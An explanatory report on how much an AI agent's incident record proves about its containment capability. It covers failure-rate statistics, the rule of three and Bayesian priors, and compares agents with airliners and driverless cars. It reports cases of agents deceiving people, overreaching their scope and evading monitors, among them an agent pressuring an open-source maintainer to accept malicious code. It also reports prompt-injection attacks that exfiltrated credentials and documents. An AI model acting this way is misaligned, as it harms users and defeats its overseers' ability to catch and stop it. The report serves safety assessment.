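# What a short incident history can and cannot show about an AI agent's containment capability

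## What does an agent's incident record measure?

An AI agent is a software system that acts on its own to carry out tasks. Most current agents are built around a large language model, with tools that let them run code, browse websites, send messages or spend money. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists research reports, online purchases and software development as typical work. An agent's mistake can do damage before anyone reads its output, so operators, the organisations that run agents, have good reason to log each time an agent does something it had no permission to do. This log, together with the amount of work it covers, makes up the agent's incident record. Before giving an agent more work or access, an operator may cite the record to show that the agent has run for some months without a severe incident.

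Here, an *incident* is an event in which an agent acts outside its permitted bounds, whether or not harm follows. The OECD, whose definition Ezell and colleagues quote, uses "incident" only for events that lead to harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. A *severe failure* is an incident that crossed a severity line fixed in advance, such as the loss of customer data that no backup can restore. A *contained incident* is one that something stopped before it crossed that line; older safety literature often calls this a "near miss". The line has to be fixed in advance because an operator who draws it after looking at the events can always put it just above the worst of them.

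### What stands between an incident and a severe failure

Anthropic's engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* describes most of the containment layers in use. Isolation keeps the agent's code inside a closed-off computing environment, either a sandbox or a virtual machine, and uses network rules to limit the addresses it can reach. Permissions determine which files, passwords and tools the agent gets, so an agent with read-only access to a database cannot wipe it. Monitoring includes automatic checks on the agent's actions and logs that people can read afterwards. Human response ranges from refusing a request to shutting the agent down. The agent may also stop by itself because its training or instructions incline it to.

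Each of these layers sometimes fails. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user for permission at each step, and users approved roughly 93% of the requests, paying less attention the more of them they saw. An automated check now catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a prompt with a buried instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address worked in 24 of 25 tries. The instruction came from the user, so nothing about it looked wrong to the agent, and only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped it. Those limits have also failed. An outside party showed that instructions hidden in a file could get another Anthropic agent to upload a user's documents through an address that the network rules had to allow. A common recommendation is therefore to stack the layers so that one makes up for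 another's weakness. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 calls this defence-in-depth, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), a summary by DFKI, the German research centre for AI.

*Containment capability* is how reliably an agent's own restraint, together with the barriers and people around it, stops a failure before it becomes severe. It is a property of the agent in a particular setting, so the same model has a different containment capability in a looser sandbox.

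An incident can count as contained even when the person who stopped it had no part in the test. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a case from August 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a cybersecurity challenge. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer, who was not involved in the test, rejected it. General monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. If the severity line is "malicious code enters a public project", this was a contained incident. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, it had no purpose-built monitoring to follow the test live, and the agent's own restraint had failed, so containment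 depended on the maintainer's judgement.

### Two factors

Every severe failure begins as an incident, so its rate splits into two parts:

$$\text{severe-failure rate} = \text{incident rate} \times q$$

where $q$ is the probability that containment fails once an incident has begun. The second factor is where the containment capability sits: in numbers, the capability is $1-q$. An agent that never leaves its bounds in the first place lowers the first factor. An agent that oversteps and then stops itself lowers the second.

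Suppose an operator's agent has completed 10,000 sessions in three months, where a session is one task from instruction to finish. The log records 20 incidents, all contained, so there have been no severe failures. The operator now plans to run one million sessions a year. If the incident rate stays at one in 500 sessions, there will be about 2,000 incidents a year, and the number that turn severe will depend on $q$. The operator would see about 20 severe failures a year if $q$ is one in 100, two a year if it is one in 1,000, and one every five years if it is one in 10,000. The three months of data barely distinguish these cases, because even if $q$ is one in 100, the agent has an 82% chance of containing all 20 incidents.

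Now suppose a second operator also ran 10,000 sessions but had no incidents. Both operators can truthfully report no severe failure in 10,000 sessions, but their records provide different evidence. If containment works independently each time, the probability of containing all of $K$ incidents is $(1-q)^K$. When $K=0$, this equals 1 whatever the value of $q$, so a sandbox with a large hole and a sandbox with none would produce the same empty log. The second operator's record therefore provides some evidence about the incident rate but none about containment capability. The first operator's record suggests a higher incident rate, but it also provides at least a little evidence about containment.

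The difference can also come from what the operator logs. If an agent tries to reach a forbidden address and the network rules block it, that is a contained incident. An operator who doesn't log blocked attempts will record "no incidents" instead of "incidents, all contained", and will lose the only observations that are evidence about $q$.

### From a count to a rate

The simplest statistical model treats sessions as *independent trials*: each has the same probability $p$ of a severe failure, and the outcome of one has no influence on the others. The number of severe failures in $n$ sessions then follows the binomial distribution,

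$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

and the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the true probability were one in 10,000. A year of a million sessions would bring about 100 severe failures, and still the agent would have a 37% chance of getting through its first 10,000 sessions without any.

Where exposure comes in hours instead of separate trials, the Poisson distribution does the same job. With a constant rate $\lambda$ and an exposure $t$,

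$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^k}{k!},$$

so that the chance of no event is $e^{-\lambda t}$. For rare events the two models nearly coincide; in the example just given they agree to four decimal places. The Poisson model also shows how much a count scatters by luck, because its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If 20 incidents a quarter is the true average, the standard deviation is about 4.5. A quarter with 15 would be unremarkable, and no sign that the agent had improved.

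The 37% is the probability of a clean record given a certain failure rate. People who read safety claims usually want the probability of a failure rate given the record, and neither model can supply that without an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. Both models can supply a 95% *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate at which a record this clean would turn up at least 5% of the time. For 10,000 sessions without a severe failure, the bound is about three in 10,000. The 95% describes the method, which over many repetitions would put the bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular agent's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

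### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The formulas assume that exposure is known, detection is complete, trials are independent and conditions don't change. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) traces what happens when these assumptions fail in automated driving, where public incident reporting is older than it is for AI agents. US regulators collect crash reports without mileage, so a firm that drives more will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are no worse. Waymo could compare crash rates in its study of 7.14 million driverless miles because it knew its own mileage.

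For agents, exposure means the amount of operation in which a failure could have happened, so its unit needs to be chosen carefully. Sessions in which an agent only summarises a document, with no network access, add almost nothing to the exposure for a data breach. Pooling runs from different models can also distort the rate. AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%) across seven models, but 17 of the 19 came from Mythos 5. The pooled figure therefore understates the rate for that model and overstates it for most of the others.

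Detection is harder to check from the record alone, because the record looks the same whether an incident was missed or never happened. The detection probability is the chance that an incident is found and logged. If it is one half, the true count is on average twice the logged count.

Incidents that share a source are not independent. The AISI agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so one run could affect the next. A related problem arises when many records come from the same publisher. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events. Among the 336 in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved actual harm, with an ordinary 95% interval of 20 to 29%. Resampling the records in blocks, one for each website that first published them, widened the interval to 15 to 38%. A single research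 site had supplied 75 of the 336. Similarly, if an operator's 20 incidents all stem from one misconfigured tool, they are closer to one observation than to 20.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much incident rates can differ when conditions change, and it is rare in reporting the number of sessions as well as the number of incidents. The research organisation Transluce used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions from two collections. It looked for monitor evasion, among other behaviours, in which an agent weakens review of its work without permission. It called a case severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, which is a looser standard than the one for a severe failure in this report. It found severe evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions in a public collection and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions of Transluce's own traffic. At the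 public collection's rate, Transluce's sessions would have included about 70 cases. Different models ran on different, non-random parts of the data, so the comparison can't show whether users, tasks or models made the difference. Still, an operator who had only Transluce's sessions would have badly underestimated the rate in the public collection.

### A real record: METR's catalogue

METR is a nonprofit research organisation that assesses whether advanced AI models could cause catastrophes. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. The list grew out of a risk assessment in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models to that assessment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

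Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own capability tests. Its staff found more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating and, after a quick review, kept the ones that seemed most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany a new model) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies in the assessment shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use.

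Each case gets a score for overreach and a score for deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the examples of breaking out of a sandbox and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Both scales have four tiers, based on the level of oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the task's bounds, and in the highest it resists an active human investigation or shutdown. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

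No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence in its logs in any of the 44 incidents, and METR concludes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every one. This is good news about the incidents that came to light, but weaker evidence about incidents in general, because an agent that had wiped its traces would be much less likely to end up in the catalogue. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The condition that monitoring be applied also matters. According to the *Progress Report*, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, although monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

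The catalogue doesn't show whether its 44 incidents arose in ten thousand sessions or a hundred million, so it can't be used to calculate an incident rate. It can't be used to estimate $q$ either, because people chose entries that were interesting and had enough detail available, and a dull incident that a sandbox stopped at once was unlikely to be included. Kumar and colleagues have the same problem with their 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources give no information about how the safeguards performed, and people seldom report controls that hold.

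Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic agent behaviour, many of them not yet public. That total includes failed attempts and some tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, which METR excludes, and the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The difference between 44 and tens of thousands therefore cannot show that agents had become worse, but it supports METR's warning about how much a list of known cases can leave out.

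## How much does a record with no severe failure prove?

For the operator with 10,000 clean sessions, the upper bound of about three in 10,000 comes from a single equation. The chance of $n$ clean sessions, $(1-p)^n$, shrinks as the failure probability $p$ grows, and the 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which it has shrunk to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so $np \approx 2.996$. Rounding up gives the *rule of three*:

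$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rule of three always slightly overstates the upper bound on the failure rate. For 30 sessions it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%. For 10,000 sessions the two differ by less than 0.2% of the exact bound.

So the record in the example is consistent with severe failure rates of up to about 1 in 3,300 sessions. At that upper bound, the expected number of future failures is three times the number of planned sessions divided by the number already recorded. If the operator now runs a million sessions, 100 times as many as the record covers, that comes to about 300 severe failures. For another 1,000 sessions, it comes to 0.3.

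### Reading the bound

The 300 is not a forecast. The bound depends only on the number of clean sessions, so an agent that will never fail and an agent that fails once in 10,000 sessions get the same bound if both happen to complete 10,000 sessions without trouble. The bound isn't an estimate of the failure rate either. The usual estimate, failures divided by sessions, is zero here, and nobody should believe that one. It helps to look at how often agents with different true rates would produce the same clean record:

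| True rate of severe failure | Chance of 10,000 clean sessions | Expected severe failures in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 3,300 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

A very safe agent would produce a clean record nearly every time, but a much worse agent would often produce one too. The record therefore doesn't justify a critic's telling the operator to expect 300 severe failures, or the operator's concluding that the agent doesn't fail.

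The third row also shows how weak a short test is. Suppose the operator would not accept 100 severe failures a year. A test of 10,000 sessions has only a 63% chance of detecting an agent with that failure rate. Statisticians call this chance the test's *power*. Raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 sessions.

### Planning a demonstration

An operator who knows which claim to support can run the formula backwards. For a confidence level $C$ and a claimed rate $p$, the required number of clean sessions is

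$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails severely at most once in a million sessions requires about 3.0 million sessions without a severe failure. Showing it with 99% confidence requires about 4.6 million. The operator's three months of sessions amount to a third of one percent of the smaller number.

A test of this kind is a zero-failure demonstration. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the same formula to decide how far a test fleet has to drive. Allowing no failures makes the test as short as possible. But the distance only counts if the route covers the relevant hazardous situations, including ones the engineers did not know about beforehand.

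If a severe failure does occur, the bound comes from a longer equation, in which the chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer has to equal 5%. For rare failures the Poisson version is accurate enough:

$$e^{-m}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{m^i}{i!} = 0.05, \qquad p \le \frac{m}{n}.$$

The number $m$ takes the place of the 3 in the rule of three:

| Severe failures seen | Numerator $m$ | Bound after 10,000 sessions | Sessions needed to support one in a million |
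|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 in 3,300 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1 in 2,100 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1 in 1,600 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 1 in 1,300 | 7.8 million |

One failure therefore ends a zero-failure demonstration, and a plan that tolerates one failure needs over 50% more sessions. The operator can't add the missing sessions after the failure, because always allowing that extension gives a bad agent a second chance to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rules out extending a test for this reason.

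A record with one severe failure can be much stronger evidence than a clean record of the same length. If a developer claims that an agent fails severely in one in a million sessions, and the claim is true, the chance of any severe failure in 10,000 sessions is 1%, so one failure would nearly refute the claim. But 10,000 clean sessions would barely support it, because an agent with ten times that failure rate would produce them 90% of the time. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a fatal failure in a self-driving car would also force the developer to redesign the car, which could make the earlier test data obsolete.

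Good agents also often fail these tests. An agent whose true failure rate is half the claimed rate passes a zero-failure test at 95% confidence only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate must be about 28 times lower than the claimed rate. Allowing three failures instead of none raises the first agent's chance of passing from 22% to 46%, but the test then requires 7.75 million sessions instead of 3.0 million.

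### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. A common requirement for critical systems on civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is a reasonable requirement, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what evidence could support such a figure.

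They began with the best possible test result, a period $t_0$ without any failure. For an observer who starts out completely ignorant of the failure rate, the chance of lasting a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If an observer starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, a system that has run without failure has an even chance of lasting as long again. The observer would need to watch a billion failure-free hours before concluding that the system has an even chance of lasting another billion. The operator's agent would have an even chance of another 10,000 clean sessions, but only about a 1% chance of a million. The 1% depends heavily on the starting assumption. An observer with good reasons to expect a low failure rate would get a higher figure, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that this figure would rest mostly on those reasons. Someone who tests for 1,000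 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test.

Fixing each fault as it appears tends to bring a system closer to the target more and more slowly. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 6,380 to 74,364, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

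A good development method doesn't provide enough assurance either. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of its $n$ previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, that chance is about 92%, which leaves a lot of doubt if the eleventh system has to be almost perfect. Mathematical proof can help, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

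Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so engineers running ten copies around the clock would wait 114,155 years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years on average.

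An operator might build a very reliable containment system from less reliable layers, such as a sandbox and a monitor, but can't multiply the layers' failure rates without evidence that they fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate engineers can verify by testing. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But if they share a weakness, the true rate of joint failure could be once in ten million hours, and Butler and Finelli note that even 100 years of testing would most likely not reveal it. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint errors than independence would predict.

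These arguments concern claims about very rare failures in systems that take a long time to test. Testing can support much stronger claims when each trial is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing even to the one-in-a-billion target takes about 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Agent developers can run many test sessions in parallel, so they can accumulate test time more easily than aircraft engineers can. But Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and a million easy sessions would provide little evidence about how an agent behaves in hard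 ones.

### How many miles without a death?

Cars offer a useful comparison because their exposure has an obvious unit and human drivers provide a benchmark. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were at least as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Putting that rate into the zero-failure formula gives

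$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance, and would have to do so without a single death. Far fewer miles are needed for more frequent events. The same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take about two months. For reported crashes, it would need 1.6 million miles without one, which would take about a month.

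The 275 million miles are a minimum. The requirement grows quickly once deaths occur, as they sometimes will with real cars. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate near the human one would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20%. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for their 100 cars, to have an 80% chance of showing this.

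The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. One objection in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A larger fleet makes the test more practical but doesn't reduce the miles required. In the same discussion, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who defended the original conclusion for cases in which accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

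Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's calculation, Waymo has nearly covered the minimum distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, so its record is not failure-free if every fatal crash counts as a failure. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that in January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes the death of a motorcyclist that September, who ran into the back of a turning Waymo and landed in the path of another car. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a later death, after the June cut-off.

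If the first two crashes were the only fatal ones in the 271.3 million miles, the observed rate would be about 0.7 per 100 million miles and the upper bound about 2.3. The human figure of 1.09 lies between them, so the record can't show which is safer on this measure. The comparison is also rough, because the human figure counts deaths rather than crashes and covers the whole country, including roads that Waymo seldom uses. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

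Counting only deaths that the driverless car caused would make the comparison unfair, because the human figure includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. If the car caused none, the bound would fall to about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human figure.

The same mileage is more than enough to assess less rare events. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, or 55 fewer crashes, and 82% fewer injury crashes of any severity. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, found a difference in ordinary crashes with far less driving. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles that were serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers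 would have had. These findings give some reason to expect fewer deaths too, but they don't measure the death rate directly.

### What a short record can rule out

A short record with no severe failures is good evidence against a high failure rate. At 95% confidence, 59 clean sessions are enough to rule out a rate above 1 in 20, 299 to rule out 1 in 100, and 2,995 to rule out 1 in 1,000. Ten thousand clean sessions are very strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would have had ten severe failures on average, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. These figures assume that the log is complete and that the sessions are independent and resemble the planned work.

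For some uses, ruling out a high failure rate is enough. Zhao and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, for which a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 miles might suffice. About 3,000 failure-free miles would support that claim.

The operator with the 10,000 clean sessions can also expand in steps instead of going straight to a million. If the next step is 20,000 sessions, a failure rate at the current bound would produce about six severe failures, compared with 300 in a million sessions. If those 20,000 sessions are also clean, the combined record of 30,000 lowers the bound to 1 in 10,000.

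## What does Bayesian inference add when events are few or absent?

An operator with 10,000 clean sessions who plans to run 20,000 more wants to know how likely those sessions are to bring a severe failure. An upper confidence bound can't answer that. Bayesian inference can, but whoever assesses the agent first has to say how plausible the various failure rates were before the record came in. These probabilities form the *prior*. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each rate by its *likelihood*, the chance that an agent with that rate would have produced the record. Dividing by the overall chance of the record makes the results add up to one, and they form the *posterior*:

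$$P(\text{rate}\mid\text{record}) = \frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{rate})\;P(\text{rate})}{P(\text{record})}.$$

### Adding a record to a prior

The arithmetic is easiest when the prior for the failure probability $p$ is a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$f(p) \propto p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A record of $k$ severe failures in $n$ sessions has a likelihood proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Multiplying it by the prior adds the exponents and gives

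$$p^{a+k-1}(1-p)^{b+n-k-1},$$

which is another beta distribution. The assessor has simply added the failures to $a$ and the clean sessions to $b$, so the mean is now $(a+k)/(a+b+n)$. A beta prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of $a$ failures in $a+b$ trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*.

When exposure is measured in hours, the gamma distribution has the same role for the failure rate $\lambda$. Its density is proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$, and the likelihood of $x$ failures in $t_0$ hours is proportional to $\lambda^x e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Their product is proportional to a gamma density with parameters $a+x$ and $b+t_0$, so the mean changes from $a/b$ to $(a+x)/(b+t_0)$. Priors that keep their form in this way are called *conjugate*.

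Laplace's uniform prior, with $a=b=1$, treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After the operator's 10,000 sessions without a severe failure, it gives a posterior mean of about 1 in 10,000. The Jeffreys prior, with $a=b=\tfrac12$, puts more weight near 0 and near 1, and gives about 1 in 20,000. Statisticians call both priors *noninformative* because they are meant to have little influence on the result, but here the choice between them changes the expected number of severe failures by a factor of two.

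The uniform and Jeffreys priors also give different upper bounds. Under the uniform prior, there is a 5% probability that the rate is above 3 in 10,000, which matches the rule of three, while under the Jeffreys prior that threshold is 1.9 in 10,000. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) report in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that, of the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three.

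Winkler and colleagues object that such priors are unrealistic as well as inconsistent. Both put half their probability on values of $p$ above 0.5, and nobody would deploy an agent they thought had an even chance of failing severely in most of its sessions. An assessor who knows something about the agent will start with a different prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses three priors with different shapes but the same mean of 1 in 10,000. The table applies them to the operator's record and adds a more optimistic prior for comparison.

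| Prior | Mean before the record | Mean after 10,000 clean sessions | Expected severe failures in the next million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: $a=1$, $b=1$ | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Jeffreys: $a=0.5$, $b=0.5$ | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| $a=2$, $b=20{,}000$ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 67 |
| $a=1$, $b=10{,}000$ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| $a=0.1$, $b=1{,}000$ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 9 |
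| $a=1$, $b=99{,}999$ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 9 |

The same record is compatible with expecting 9 severe failures or 100. The bottom two rows show the same figure for different reasons. The optimistic prior carries as much weight as 100,000 earlier sessions, so 10,000 new ones hardly move it. The prior in the row above carries about as much weight as 1,000 sessions. It already put most of its probability on very low rates and a little on high ones, and the clean record has removed most of the probability on high rates.

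One way to deal with this is to report how much the estimate changes with the choice of prior. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems built from several language-model agents, updates a set of beta priors with the same test results and gives the range of posterior means. This range leaves out the random variation from limited testing, so it isn't an interval that probably contains the true rate.

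An assessor with relevant experience can do better than a noninformative prior. Winkler and colleagues describe a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and an assessor might reasonably be 95% sure that the new one is no more than five times as bad. A beta prior that fits those two judgements gives a posterior mean of 0.022% and a 95% upper bound of 0.11%.

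A cautious bound can be the wrong number to use. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate is set at the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000, the chance that she has the disorder is 1.8%. A prior based on expert advice gives a false-positive rate of about 1 in 14,000 and a chance of 5.3%. An operator could make the same mistake by using the rule-of-three bound for a monitor that raises its first alarm after 13,000 sessions, because overstating the false-alarm rate makes a real breach look less likely.

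### An even chance of another clean run

The previous section used Littlewood and Strigini's formula for the chance that a system with $t_0$ failure-free hours lasts another $t$. It follows from the gamma update in three steps. A flat prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible, which corresponds to $a=1$ and $b=0$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the posterior density is $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. A system with rate $\lambda$ survives a further $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging this over the posterior gives

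$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives the even chance of lasting as long again. The general formula for a record without failures is

$$\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a,$$

so the even chance is itself a product of the prior. With $a=\tfrac12$ and $b=0$ it becomes 71%. With the optimistic prior from the table, the operator's chance of another 10,000 clean sessions is about 92%.

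Tuyl and colleagues warn against a related mistake, which is to read the 3 in the rule of three as a limit on the number of events in future data. Under the uniform prior, there is about a 6% chance of more than three severe failures in another 10,000 sessions.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. They first considered setting both $a$ and $b$ close to zero, so that the prior would have little influence on the result, but with no failures in the data this gives no usable prediction. They also worked out a prior under which 1,000 hours without failure would imply an even chance of surviving a million more. With that prior, $a=0.11$ and $b=837.2$, the chance of surviving a million hours was already 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

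### Two hypotheses

It is easier to see what a clean record does when there are only two possible failure rates. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an agent fails severely once in a million sessions, but gives a 10% probability to a bad case in which it fails once in 10,000. A good agent completes 10,000 clean sessions with probability 0.990 and a bad one with probability 0.368. The probability of the bad case after such a record is therefore

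$$\frac{0.1\times0.368}{0.1\times0.368+0.9\times0.990}\approx 4\%.$$

That sounds reassuring. But a bad agent fails 100 times as often as a good one, so the remaining 4% still accounts for most of the failures the assessor should expect:

| Clean sessions so far | Probability of the bad case | Expected severe failures in the next million | Share due to the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.9 | 92% |
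| 1,000 | 9.1% | 10.1 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 4.9 | 81% |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 1.6 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 0.0006% | 1.0 | under 0.1% |

Suppose a bad agent fails once in 10,000 sessions on average. A thousand clean sessions barely change the probability that an agent is bad, because a bad agent would average only 0.1 failures in that many. A clean record over 100,000 sessions all but rules out a bad agent, which would have averaged ten failures. A clean record is strong evidence against a hypothesis only if we would expect failures by now were the hypothesis true. Before citing three quiet months, an operator should estimate how many severe failures an unacceptably bad agent would have had in that time. If the answer is well below one, the quiet months are weak evidence that the agent is acceptable.

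One severe failure in the first 10,000 sessions would have a much larger effect, raising the probability of the bad case from 10% to about 80% and the expected number of severe failures in the next million sessions from 11 to about 81.

The bad case becomes very improbable after 100,000 clean sessions because the assessor put the 10% of doubt on a failure rate of one in 10,000 sessions. If the assessor had put it on one in 100,000, the same record would leave the bad case with a probability of about 4%. In general, doubt adds most to expected failures when it is placed on a rate of about one failure in as many sessions as the record contains. A much higher rate would probably have produced a failure already, and a much lower one would do little harm. Few assessors can say exactly which rate their doubt belongs on, which is a reason to calculate with the rate that gives the most expected failures.

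### The worst prior that fits

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the worst conclusion that any of those priors gives. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the method in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*.

Take an assessor who is 99% confident that an agent fails severely in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, and can say nothing more. The 99% could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 in 1,000, so the worst prior puts all of it at 1 in 1,000. The other 1% could lie anywhere above that, so the worst prior puts it on an agent that fails every time. If $y$ is the claimed rate and $x$ the doubt about it, the probability of failure in the next session is at most

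$$y(1-x)+x = x+y-xy = 0.001+0.01-0.00001 \approx 1.1\%.$$

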